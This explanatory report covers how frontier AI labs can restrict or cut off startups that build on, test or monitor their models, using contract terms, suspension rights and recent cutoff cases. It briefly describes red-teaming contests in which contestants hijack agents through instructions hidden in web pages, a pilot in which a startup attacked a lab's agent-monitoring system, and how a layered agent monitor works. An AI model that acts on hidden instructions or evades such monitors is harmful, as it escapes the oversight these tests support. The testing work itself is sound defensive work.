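# How AI labs can cut off or limit the startups that build on and test their models

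## What startups buy from AI labs and why they depend on it

The most capable artificial intelligence models are trained by a few companies known as frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These labs sell access to their models to other businesses, and many startups have built products on them. Most of the labs' best models are closed, meaning that the lab does not publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. A startup that builds on a closed model therefore needs the lab's cooperation for as long as its product uses that model.

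Some of these customers are safety startups, for-profit companies that sell testing, monitoring, security or guardrails (filters that block harmful inputs and outputs) for AI systems. They often buy from the company whose work they check. How much power a lab has over such a customer depends on what the customer buys, through what channel, and how hard it would be to buy elsewhere.

Startups buy access to a lab's models through an application programming interface, or API. A startup opens an account, accepts the lab's terms and receives a key, a secret string that identifies the account. Its software sends requests that each contain the key, the name of a model and some text or images. The lab's servers run the model and return the answer, and the lab charges by the token, a chunk of text that averages a little less than a word. The startup sees only inputs and outputs, which researchers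 call black-box access. The lab can count the requests, screen them, refuse them or disable the key. It can't cut off access to an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download the weights and run a copy on their own machines.

### Testing, tuning and wrapping

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company whose business is attacking AI models, helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test theirs before release, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. This work is called red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, as an adversary would. Gray Swan also runs the Arena, a public site where people compete for prizes by tricking models into breaking their rules. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored its October 2026 contest, which offered $300,000. Contestants tried to hijack AI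 agents (models that take actions on a user's behalf) by hiding instructions in material the agents might read, such as web pages. Models on the public site have their guardrails on. Gray Swan also holds private contests for the labs, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails. Only the lab can supply that version of a closed model.

The firm's other products depend on this work. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, reports that the Arena has produced more than a million recorded attacks. Gray Swan uses them to train its own models, which power an automated attacker called Shade and a protective filter called Cygnal. Gray Swan owns its defences, but it keeps them current with attacks on other companies' models.

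Customers can also pay for fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further so that it does one job better. SafetyKit, which reviews content for marketplaces and payment platforms, uses fine-tuning to enforce complicated content policies. Its clients want to catch scams and banned goods rather than misbehaving AI, but a guardrail maker could tune a classifier in much the same way. OpenAI (2025) reported that SafetyKit was putting 16 billion tokens a day through OpenAI's models, up from 200 million six months earlier.

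OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the method SafetyKit uses. The customer writes a grader, a program that scores each answer the model produces in training. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a content classifier, the grader might give the top score when the model's label for a listing matches a human reviewer's. The customer keeps its data and grader, but the tuned weights stay with OpenAI and stop working when OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI is also phasing out the service, and after January 6, 2027, even active customers will not be able to start new training jobs.

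The lab can also reject a startup's training data. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer complained that OpenAI's moderation system had rejected a training file for containing too many examples that violated its policies. The developer said the file was clean and that OpenAI's own moderation model had flagged none of it. One complaint is weak evidence, but a startup building a safety classifier is probably more likely than most customers to run into such a filter, because the classifier has to learn from examples of what it should catch.

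The third use is in wrappers, products that send their users' work to another company's model and add their own instructions, rules and interface. Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a declared public purpose) in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) said at the time that it was setting up a separate product team, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents. The resulting product, Watcher, supervises agents that write code. Fixed rules handle the easy cases, a cheap model screens the remaining actions, and a stronger model makes the decision on any action the cheap one escalates. In the default setup described in Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, the cheap model is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger one is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Customers can pick other models, and large customers can use models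 they host themselves.

### Supply routes

A startup can get a closed model for its product by buying capacity from the lab that makes it, buying capacity from another provider, or having users bring their own keys. The coding tool Windsurf, which lost most of its direct supply of Claude models in 2025, has relied on all three, and Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) mentions each of them.

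A startup with first-party access contracts directly with the lab. The lab sets the price, the permitted uses and the rate limit (the maximum number of requests or tokens it accepts in a given time), and it can disable the startup's API key without anyone else's approval.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell labs' models. McEachran (2026) reported in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and 48% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud partners. The cloud company manages the customer's account and billing, while the lab decides whether the cloud company may offer the model at all. A reseller can sometimes keep supporting a model on its own schedule. In February 2026, Microsoft gave existing customers more time to fine-tune two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o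 and GPT-4o mini, and advertised its Foundry service as the only place to do it (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

AI labs differ on who counts as the seller when a customer buys their models through a cloud company. In its accounts, Anthropic treats itself as the primary provider and the clouds as distribution channels, whereas OpenAI treats Microsoft as the primary provider for sales through Azure, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. These accounting positions don't settle who may cut off a customer, but they suggest that a startup should read each reseller's contract rather than assume that buying through a cloud works the same way for every lab.

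Under the remaining arrangement, bring your own key, the user opens an account with the lab and enters its API key into the startup's software. The startup then doesn't need its own access to the model to serve that user. But the lab still runs the model, its terms bind the user, and it can close the user's account. The startup also loses any income from reselling tokens, and its customers have to do some of the setup.

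### The hold-up problem

Platform risk is the risk that a supplier a business depends on will change its terms, price or access, or enter the same market. Economists model much of this as the hold-up problem. Che and Sákovics, in *The Hold-up Problem*, say that hold-up arises when someone makes an investment specific to a trading relationship and their partner can then seize part of the return. *The holdup game* (2020) credits the modern usage to the economist Victor Goldberg, who observed in 1976 that a firm can choose among suppliers before it decides where to put its plants. Once the relationship has begun, the chosen supplier faces less competition and can "hold up" the customer.

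The standard example is from the American car industry in the 1920s. Fisher Body was the only company that could make car bodies to General Motors' specifications, and it supposedly raised its prices when demand rose far more than expected. The Economics Network, which teaches the problem as a classroom game, warns that this story is sharply disputed. The logic holds even if the story is false, as an example with invented numbers shows.

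Suppose a startup plans a monitoring product around one lab's model. It will spend $400,000 on prompts, tests and integration work that are useless with any other model. Customers will pay $1,000,000 over the product's life, and the API bill will be $300,000 at today's prices. The startup expects a profit of $300,000, so it goes ahead.

Once the startup has built the product, it can't recover the $400,000 it spent. It will therefore keep buying as long as the API bill stays below the $1,000,000 that customers pay. If the lab raises the bill to $900,000, the startup loses $300,000 overall but carries on, because closing down would mean losing the full $400,000.

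When a startup can switch to a rival model, the most the lab can add to its bill is the cost of switching. Suppose the rival also charges $300,000 and switching costs $150,000. The startup will leave once the first lab's bill passes $450,000, and at that price it still makes $150,000.

Harm can also come before anyone raises a price, through what economists call underinvestment. If the startup with no alternative expects the lab to end up with half of the $700,000 that remains after the original API bill, its own half, $350,000, would not cover the $400,000 it must spend. It therefore never builds the product, even though the product was worth building.

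A contract that fixed every term for the life of the product would remove the problem. *Market-induced Asset Specificity* (Lewin-Solomons, 2004) explains that firms rarely have such a contract because nobody can write a complete one, and the task gets harder the longer an investment takes to pay off. In AI, an investment can easily take longer to pay off than the model stays available. When OpenAI described SafetyKit's business in September 2025, the newest model SafetyKit used was GPT-5, which was about a month old. OpenAI has scheduled that version for shutdown on December 11, 2026. A startup negotiating in 2025 could hardly have specified which model it would need in 2028, let alone the price.

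This example uses price, but changes to other terms can have the same effect. The startup can lose the same money if the lab lowers its rate limit or bans a profitable use, or if the lab releases a competing product.

### Why safety startups are more exposed

A startup depends less on a lab if it can switch to another supplier, and wrappers and testers differ greatly in how easily they can. Apollo can replace Claude in Watcher with another company's model, though it would have to recalibrate the product because models behave differently as monitors. Apollo Research's *Watcher* describes GPT models as overly suspicious and Claude models as sometimes too trusting of their own reasoning. A tuned classifier is harder to move because its maker has to train a new one, though it can reuse its data and perhaps its grader. It can also start from an open-weight model built for the purpose, such as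 the one in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. Not every wrapper thinks it can switch. SafetyKit's founder called OpenAI the only supplier reliable at both deep reasoning and multimodal work (work that mixes text with images and other material). The remark comes from OpenAI's own marketing and is more than a year old, but a company that believes this would find it hard to leave.

A startup that tests a lab's model can't switch to a rival's. If a bank wants to know whether Claude can be tricked into leaking account data, a report on Gemini won't help. The tester therefore has no rival offer to limit what the lab can demand. If the lab cuts it off, it may be able to run its tests through the bank's own account. A firm that tests several labs' models would lose only one line of work, and its attack methods may carry over to other models. But a tester with no access to a model can't sell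 tests of it. The problem is worse for work that needs more than the public product, because labs usually grant deeper access through private contracts, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Labs also compete with the safety startups they supply. OpenAI offers a free model that flags harmful text and images, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Guardrail companies charge for a similar service. In March 2026, OpenAI announced it would buy Promptfoo, a startup whose tools test AI applications for weaknesses such as data leaks and jailbreaks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Promptfoo promised to keep supporting many providers' models. OpenAI now directs users of its discontinued evaluation tool to Promptfoo, so independent companies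 that sell similar tests compete with a firm their supplier owns and recommends. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes the labs as moving into the cybersecurity market too.

The same labs are also customers of startups that test their models. Holmes reported in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular, a startup that tests how people might use models for cyberattacks or fraud. A lab can therefore put pressure on a tester by ending paid work as well as by restricting API access. Labs also depend on testers to some extent. Link counted 11 recent system cards (the reports that labs publish about a new model's abilities and risks) that cite Gray Swan, and a lab that drove off its outside testers would have less to include in these reports.

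Apollo deals with AI labs as suppliers, competitors and pilot partners. It buys their models for Watcher, and it acknowledges that auto-mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, tackles the same core problem as its own product. It has also run pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in the OpenAI pilot it attacked the company's system for reviewing what its coding agent does, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*.

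The difference in size makes the relationship more lopsided. McEachran reported that no single customer brought in more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a young testing company's API bill must be a tiny fraction of that. The lab would lose almost no revenue directly by cutting such a company off. It is more likely to hold back because other customers may worry that they are next and move to a rival lab.

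A lab's leverage over these companies starts with the contract. The lab usually drafts it and can use it to forbid customers from building rival products. The lab can also suspend an account, end the relationship, or keep the account open but withhold the model's help for certain uses or from certain users. Lower rate limits, higher prices and the retirement of a model version can each suddenly damage a working product. The lab also decides whether companies whose business is attacking models have permission to test them.

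## What the contracts allow the labs to do

A lab's standard business terms determine what a startup may build, when the lab may cut it off, and how much money the startup can recover if the lab does so wrongly. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a startup usually has to accept the ones posted online.

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement is probably still a good guide to its standard contract. The current agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, and was still in force in October. The passages that ConductAtlas quotes from it match the 2025 text. A version that OpenAI offers to US government buyers, approved in April 2026, also keeps the 2025 wording on competing models.

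### Competing products and competing models

A competing-use clause forbids customers to use a lab's service or its outputs to build products that compete with the lab's. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not access its services "to build a competing product or service". The ban includes training competing AI models and reselling the service without approval. Customers also may not reverse engineer or duplicate the service, or support anyone else's attempt to do any of these things.

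OpenAI has a narrower rule. Its customers may not use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, apart from a "Permitted Exception" for some classifiers and some fine-tuning. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also focus on models, barring customers from using services such as the Gemini API and Google AI Studio (a workbench for developers) to develop models that compete with those services. ConductAtlas lists a ban on developing competing models in the version dated March 2026, which was still in force in October.

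Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of Grok, now sells to businesses under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers from training any AI system on outputs unless their order form (the record of a particular purchase) allows it. The ban applies even if the trained system doesn't compete with Grok.

The main difference is that Anthropic restricts what customers may sell, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI restrict what models customers may make. Suppose a startup sells a tool that drafts replies to customer complaints by calling a lab's model, and the lab then launches a similar tool. The startup has trained no model, so it would not breach the competing-use clauses of OpenAI, Google or SpaceXSI. But if the lab were Anthropic, it could say that the startup is using Claude to build a competing product.

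Labs have changed how much they forbid. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from developing any machine learning models or related technology, even if these didn't compete with Google's. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* prohibited using its services to help develop any product "similar to or competitive with any Service", which was at least as broad as Anthropic's clause. The main agreement of October 2026 no longer contains that ban, but it requires customers to follow a separate acceptable use policy, which SpaceXSI can update.

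Anthropic's contract doesn't define "competing". Claude can draft, translate, write code and answer questions on almost any subject, so a lot of software competes with it in some sense. Anthropic can't intend to forbid all of that software, because the contract allows customers to use its models to power products they sell. But the contract contains no test for telling an acceptable product from a forbidden one.

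### A harm classifier trained on a lab's outputs

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. For example, a startup that wants to sell a filter for harmful messages might collect 200,000 messages, use a lab's model to label each one harmful or harmless, and train its own small model on the labels. The filter then runs on the startup's servers and costs far less per message than the lab's model would.

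OpenAI deals with this case most directly. Its Permitted Exception lets customers use outputs to develop models meant mainly to categorise, classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute these models or make them commercially available to third parties. A marketplace can therefore train a filter on GPT's labels to screen its own listings, but a safety startup that sells such a filter to marketplaces falls outside the exception. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) already contained this condition.

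A startup outside the exception breaks the rule only if its model competes with OpenAI's products and services. A harm filter probably does, because OpenAI has its own free moderation model. The exception for classifiers also suggests that OpenAI thinks some of them could compete.

The phrase "made commercially available" is harder to apply to some arrangements. For example, a content-review company might keep its classifier in-house and sell only the resulting decisions, such as "remove this listing". Its clients never have access to the model, but they do pay for its output, so the phrase could be read as either covering the classifier or excluding it.

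The exception also lets customers use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid services, and in this case OpenAI doesn't forbid them to sell the result. This would be the safe option for a guardrail company, but OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning, so the half of the exception most useful to companies selling classifiers will soon help them much less.

Anthropic makes no exception for classifiers, so the startup may build its filter only if the filter doesn't compete with something Anthropic offers. The startup can argue that Anthropic sells general-purpose models, while a filter does one narrow job. Anthropic can answer that the filter's buyers would otherwise pay Anthropic to screen their messages with Claude. That answer is realistic, because SafetyKit pays OpenAI for very similar work. If the startup loses the argument, it might also lack clear title to its 200,000 labels,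 because Anthropic transfers its rights in outputs on the condition that the customer complies with the terms. OpenAI attaches no such condition to its transfer of rights.

The startup has a better case with Google, because a small harm filter is not much like the Gemini API. Google could still point out that Gemini can do the same screening.

SpaceXSI has the strictest and clearest rule. Training the filter on Grok's labels is a breach unless the order form permits it, even if the startup never sells the filter. The ban covers only training, so the startup could pay people to label its training data and use Grok's labels just to check the finished filter. OpenAI bans using outputs to "develop" a competing model, and developing a model may well include checking it.

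### An agent monitor that competes with the lab's own

Suppose a startup sells a monitor for coding agents. The monitor uses a lab's model to check whether each action an agent proposes is dangerous, and blocks the action if it is flagged. The startup does not train any models. The lab then adds a similar monitor to its own coding agent. Apollo's Watcher is in roughly this position relative to Anthropic's auto-mode.

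The startup doesn't violate OpenAI's competing-use clause, because it uses outputs to make decisions about an agent's actions and doesn't develop a model from them. It would violate the clause if it saved GPT's verdicts and trained a cheaper monitor on them, because that monitor would be a classifier made for sale, like the harm filter. Many startups would want to train such a monitor to cut their API bills.

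Google's clause also doesn't prohibit the original monitor. But the general terms covering Google's APIs had customers acknowledge that Google might develop competing products (Google, 2021), so a startup couldn't object if Google launched a rival. The terms for Grok have become more favorable to startups. The earlier xAI clause would have prohibited the monitor as soon as xAI sold something similar. SpaceXSI now expressly lets customers build its models into their own products and offer those products to others.

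Anthropic's terms leave the most room for dispute. They allow customers to power their own products with its models, which favours the startup because a monitor that calls Claude to judge an action is such a product. The startup could also argue that it wasn't competing when it built the monitor, because Anthropic didn't have one yet. Anthropic could reply that the permission is subject to the ban on competing products, and that the startup still accesses Claude whenever it improves or runs the monitor.

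Anthropic's terms are ambiguous. They don't specify when a product must compete with Anthropic's to be prohibited, and they don't distinguish between using Claude to write a product and using Claude inside one. Under the broader reading, Anthropic can put a customer in breach by launching a competing product.

A careful startup would ask for permission in advance. But the contract's phrase "except as expressly approved by Anthropic" comes straight after the ban on reselling and may apply only to that ban. A signed amendment would remove the doubt, if Anthropic agreed to one.

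### Suspension and termination

Anthropic can terminate a customer's contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, so these arguments about competition matter less than they seem to. The customer can leave without any waiting period. Anthropic must also give 30 days' notice when a customer commits a material breach, and the customer can save the contract by fixing the problem in that time. Anthropic can terminate immediately only if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to serve the customer.

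Anthropic can suspend a customer's access without a waiting period, and without ending the contract, if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer is breaking its usage policy or building a competing product. It promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice, and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the customer has fixed the problem.

Anthropic may suspend a customer for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct, including when serving it would materially raise the cost of providing the service or when one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts off something the service needs. The cost provision gives Anthropic considerable leverage in the hold-up problem, because it can suspend a customer that becomes expensive to serve until the cost comes down, as well as raise the price.

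Anthropic may also suspend a startup's whole account if a single user misuses the startup's product in a way that violates the usage policy. If the user has their own account under the startup's, OpenAI can ask the startup to suspend that user and step in itself only if the startup doesn't do so promptly. But OpenAI can still suspend a startup that breaks the agreement, and startups are responsible for what their users do.

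OpenAI's terms give a customer more security against termination, because OpenAI has no general right to end the contract for convenience. It can terminate when a customer commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days of written notice, or when the customer goes out of business or becomes insolvent. It may also withdraw a service that seems likely to infringe someone's intellectual property, if it can't find a practical way around the problem. A startup with a one-year order has some security for that year, but one on a short term has much less, because OpenAI may decline to renew when the term ends.

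OpenAI can suspend service much more easily. It may do so if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or any of OpenAI's policies, or to deal with a "Security Emergency". That term covers use that could reasonably create a security risk or a credible risk of harm, and use that could expose OpenAI to liability. OpenAI says it will try to warn the customer first, but it can skip the warning where reasonably necessary. It also promises reasonable efforts to restore access promptly once it verifies that the customer has fixed the problem.

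Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI could suspend an account for policy violations only if they were repeated or material, and it promised reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the issue first. The 2025 terms allow suspension for any violation and drop that promise. However, they no longer let OpenAI terminate the whole contract for repeated or material violations, as the 2023 terms did.

A stronger buyer can get better terms. OpenAI's contract for US government customers lets it suspend service only if the law requires it or there is a Security Emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. A customer's violation of the agreement is not enough by itself, and OpenAI must keep providing the service while the two sides dispute an alleged breach. Some of these terms follow from federal procurement law, which a startup can't invoke, but OpenAI can evidently run its business without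 a right to suspend every customer that breaks a rule.

Either SpaceXSI or the customer can end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, and SpaceXSI refunds unused prepaid fees if it ends the contract. Before suspending a customer for a material breach, SpaceXSI must usually allow at least two business days to fix the problem, but it can skip this step for urgent security risks, illegal activity and repeated violations. It can also throttle or block particular requests without notice if it reasonably believes that a customer has broken the rules, so the customer's product may start to fail before any formal suspension. Customers still owe the fees that accrue during a suspension.

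### What a startup can recover

Suppose a startup pays a lab $20,000 a month and makes $50,000 a month in profit on its product. If the lab wrongly terminates the contract and the startup needs four months to rebuild on another model, the startup loses $200,000 in profit.

Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits, lost revenue and the cost of buying a substitute, which are the main losses a startup suffers when it is cut off. The terms also cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. That cap is $240,000 here, which would cover this loss, but because of the exclusions the startup might be able to claim little more than the fees it had paid for service it never received.

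Anthropic accepts no liability for suspensions. A startup could argue that this protection covers only suspensions on the grounds listed in the contract, so Anthropic would lose it if it had no reasonable basis for believing that one of those grounds applied. Even if the startup won that argument, the contract's general exclusion of lost profits would still apply.

OpenAI sets a similar cap and also excludes lost profits, but it lifts both limits for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A startup might therefore recover its full loss if it could prove that OpenAI had deliberately cut it off without grounds. That would be hard to prove, since OpenAI holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

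The exclusions favour OpenAI. If a customer breaks the rule on competing models, OpenAI may claim its lost profits, up to the 12-month cap, or beyond it if the breach was wilful. When a contract with a minimum spending commitment ends, the customer must also pay the rest of that minimum at once, unless the customer terminated for cause. A startup that OpenAI terminates for breach could therefore owe this money as well as lose its product.

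| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing use | No competing products, services or models | No competing models developed from outputs, with an exception for classifiers the customer doesn't sell | No AI system trained on outputs without permission in the order form |
| Warning before suspension | None required | Reasonable efforts, but OpenAI may skip it where necessary | Usually at least two business days to fix the problem |
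| Termination without a breach | 30 days' notice | No general right during the term | 30 days' notice |
| Appeal | 45 days of talks, then arbitration | 60 days of talks, then arbitration | Courts in Wichita County, Texas |
| Liability | 12 months' fees, no lost profits, nothing for a suspension | 12 months' fees, no lost profits, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees, no lost profits, with a similar exception, and nothing for a suspension |

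None of the three labs promises in these agreements that a suspension will be reviewed by anyone outside the team that imposed it. A startup that can't persuade the lab informally has to begin a legal dispute. With Anthropic and OpenAI, this means arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. A startup whose only product has stopped working may run out of money before the 45 or 60 days of talks end.

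A court order restoring access would help a startup more than damages. Anthropic lets either side ask for equitable relief, which includes such orders, without going through the talks and arbitration first. OpenAI's exception is narrower and covers only orders to stop unauthorised use of its services or infringement of intellectual property. OpenAI would mostly bring those claims against a customer, so a startup seeking to regain access would have to go through the slower process of talks and arbitration.

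Public pressure might work faster than either, but the contracts limit that too. Under OpenAI's terms, neither side may make any public statement about their relationship without the other's written permission. Read literally, this would stop a startup from announcing that OpenAI had suspended it. SpaceXSI treats "performance information relating to the Services" as its own confidential information. A testing company that buys access under these terms and publishes how often Grok fails its tests could face a claim that it breached confidentiality. It could respond that it owns the outputs behind its figures.

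### New terms and new owners

A startup that complies with a lab's contract today may not comply next month. Anthropic can change its terms at any time, and the new version takes effect 30 days after Anthropic posts it or otherwise gives notice. Changes that respond to new laws apply immediately. Anthropic doesn't apply changes retroactively, so a startup isn't in breach for having sold a product before the new terms prohibited it. But the startup would then have to stop selling the product or stop using Anthropic's models.

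OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of updates to its terms that it judges to have a material effect on customers, except for updates required by law. Updates generally don't apply to an order form that both sides have already signed. Customers that buy through an automated web page don't get this protection, so the startups with the least bargaining power are the most exposed to new terms.

The labs make their usage policies and other rules part of the main contract, so customers also have to watch several documents at once. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, override the main agreement wherever the two conflict. They also warn that OpenAI doesn't promise to keep beta services available, which matters to any startup that builds on a preview. SpaceXSI needs the customer's signature to change its main agreement, but it can update its acceptable use policy without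 it, and it can always end the contract with 30 days' notice if a customer refuses new terms. Price changes and model retirements have separate rules.

The contracts can also complicate the sale of a startup, because the buyer will often want the startup's API contracts. Anthropic may transfer ("assign") its contracts when it sells its business, but a customer needs Anthropic's written consent to do the same. OpenAI lets either side transfer the agreement, with 30 days' notice, to a company that takes over substantially all of that side's business. SpaceXSI also allows such transfers by either side and doesn't require consent.

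The form of the sale can also matter. If a buyer acquires the startup's shares, the startup usually remains the customer, so the contract may not need to be assigned. This wouldn't help much if the buyer were a rival that Anthropic didn't want to supply, because Anthropic could still end the contract on 30 days' notice. That risk may lead buyers to offer less for a startup that depends on Claude.

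### Why labs want these powers

The labs have good reasons for some of these terms. A frontier lab spends enormous sums on training a model, but a competitor can distil it for the price of the API calls, by sending it many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. Musk has testified that xAI used outputs from OpenAI's models to train Grok, according to *Elon Musk Testifies xAI Trained Grok on OpenAI Model Outputs*. xAI now has the strictest ban on training with outputs.

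Abuse and legal duties justify quick suspension. If someone is using a stolen API key to attack a hospital, a lab can't wait 30 days or until it has enough evidence for a trial. Anthropic and OpenAI must also obey US sanctions and export controls, and may have to stop serving a customer at once when the law changes. Even a well-run lab will sometimes suspend an innocent customer, and unlimited liability for every mistake might make it too slow to stop abuse.

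None of these reasons explains why a lab should forbid a product that only calls its model. The agent monitor in the second example doesn't copy Claude or abuse it, and its maker pays for every request. Clauses against competing products are common in software and data contracts, where suppliers use them to avoid helping their rivals. That motive is ordinary, but it has little to do with protecting a model from theft or misuse. OpenAI and Google have the same reasons to fear distillation, and they rely on clauses about models rather than products.

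Critics object that such a clause is vague and that an interested party enforces it. Anthropic decides which products to launch, can suspend a customer it believes is competing with them, and gains if the customer's product disappears. The same power can deter a company that sells safety tools from building some products, since the lab may add a similar tool to its own products at any time.

Two terms that are easy to miss make the vagueness worse for customers. Courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, but Anthropic has customers agree that neither side counts as the drafter. SpaceXSI has a similar term. Anthropic also doesn't waive its rights by waiting to enforce them, so it could tolerate a customer's competing monitor for two years and then object.

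Anthropic could answer that its belief has to be reasonable, so an arbitrator could overrule a suspension that had no real basis. But Anthropic can also end the contract on 30 days' notice, so a startup that won such a case might get its access back for only a month.

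## Cases in which startups and rivals lost access

The best-known cutoffs so far have affected coding tools and rival labs rather than companies that test or monitor AI. In the widest one, a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer. Safety startups buy from the same labs on similar terms, so these cases are the best available guide to what might provoke a cutoff, how much warning a startup would get and how it might cope.

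### Windsurf

Windsurf makes an AI code editor. In 2025 it bought access to Claude models from Anthropic while competing with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic seems to have accepted this arrangement until Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic gave less than five days' notice, according to The Mainstream's *Windsurf CEO Blasts Anthropic for Cutting Claude 3 Access* (2025).

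Anthropic first explained that it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships" (quoted in the news roundup *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, spoke more directly at a conference that week, saying, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also said Anthropic was short of computing power.

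Both reasons may be true. A shortage would explain why Anthropic had to limit some customers' capacity, and the reported purchase would explain why it chose Windsurf. The shortage alone doesn't explain that choice, because Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. Anthropic therefore cut Windsurf's capacity largely because of a purchase that OpenAI had not announced at the time and never completed.

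Anthropic's current standard terms require 30 days' notice to end a contract, but Windsurf described losing capacity, not its contract. Unless a contract reserves a fixed amount of capacity, a lab may be able to cut most of a customer's supply without ending the contract. Windsurf may also have negotiated its own terms, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic owed it more than five days' notice.

Windsurf turned to other companies to run the Claude 3 models. They couldn't meet all the demand at first, so Windsurf stopped including these models in its free plan and in trials of its paid plan. Those users could still access the models with their own Anthropic API keys. Windsurf also cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw some demand away from Claude. Mohan soon said he had found enough capacity for the near term. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released in May,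 was harder to replace because Windsurf could offer it only to users with their own keys.

In July, Google hired Windsurf's executives and some of its key staff. On July 14, Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, announced that it was buying the rest of the company. Two days later, Cognition reported that all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Free users still needed their own keys.

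Cognition competes with Claude Code at least as directly as Windsurf did, so competition alone doesn't seem to have been the problem. Anthropic most likely restored Windsurf's access because OpenAI was no longer about to own it, although Anthropic may also have had more computing power by then.

### OpenAI and xAI

Later that summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was systematically comparing Claude with its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which drew on reporting by WIRED. The tests covered coding, creative writing, and how Claude handled prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

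Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under its ban on building competing products and on reverse engineering. The Decoder mentioned no notice period. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that labs routinely evaluate each other's systems. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, called the decision disappointing and pointed out that OpenAI had not cut off Anthropic in return.

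OpenAI could use its own models instead of Claude to write code, but it needed access to Claude to compare it with GPT-5. Anthropic promised to keep allowing API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but it didn't clarify whether OpenAI would get it.

It is still unclear whether Anthropic kept its promise to let OpenAI test Claude after the cutoff. The two companies published safety tests of each other's models at the end of August 2025, but they had begun that testing earlier in the summer, so it doesn't show that OpenAI still had access afterward. Neither company seems to have settled the question publicly since.

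The promise would be hard to apply even if Anthropic meant to keep it, because the same test can both evaluate safety and help improve a competing model. Suppose OpenAI sends Claude 1,000 prompts about self-harm and finds that Claude handles 50 of them better than GPT-5 does. This is a safety evaluation, but OpenAI also learns which 50 prompts to work on in its own model.

Safety startups can face the same ambiguity. Gray Swan also uses the attacks it collects to improve its filter, Cygnal, which could compete with safeguards the labs sell. Anthropic evidently doesn't mind, since it sponsors Gray Swan's contest. A testing company with a worse relationship with Anthropic couldn't count on that tolerance.

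In January 2026, Anthropic also cut off engineers at xAI, who had been using Claude through Cursor, another code editor. The website The State of AI reports that an xAI co-founder told staff that the Anthropic models had stopped responding and that the team would be less productive. xAI trains a rival model, and using Claude for that work would breach Anthropic's competing-use clause. Anthropic blocked the engineers without cutting off Cursor, so buying Claude through another company's product did not protect them.

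### Cursor

Cursor had bought models from OpenAI for nearly four years when SpaceX acquired it for $60 billion in stock. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI in February 2026, so Cursor now had the same owner as Grok. The purchase closed on August 14, and on August 28 OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end its contract with Cursor on November 12.

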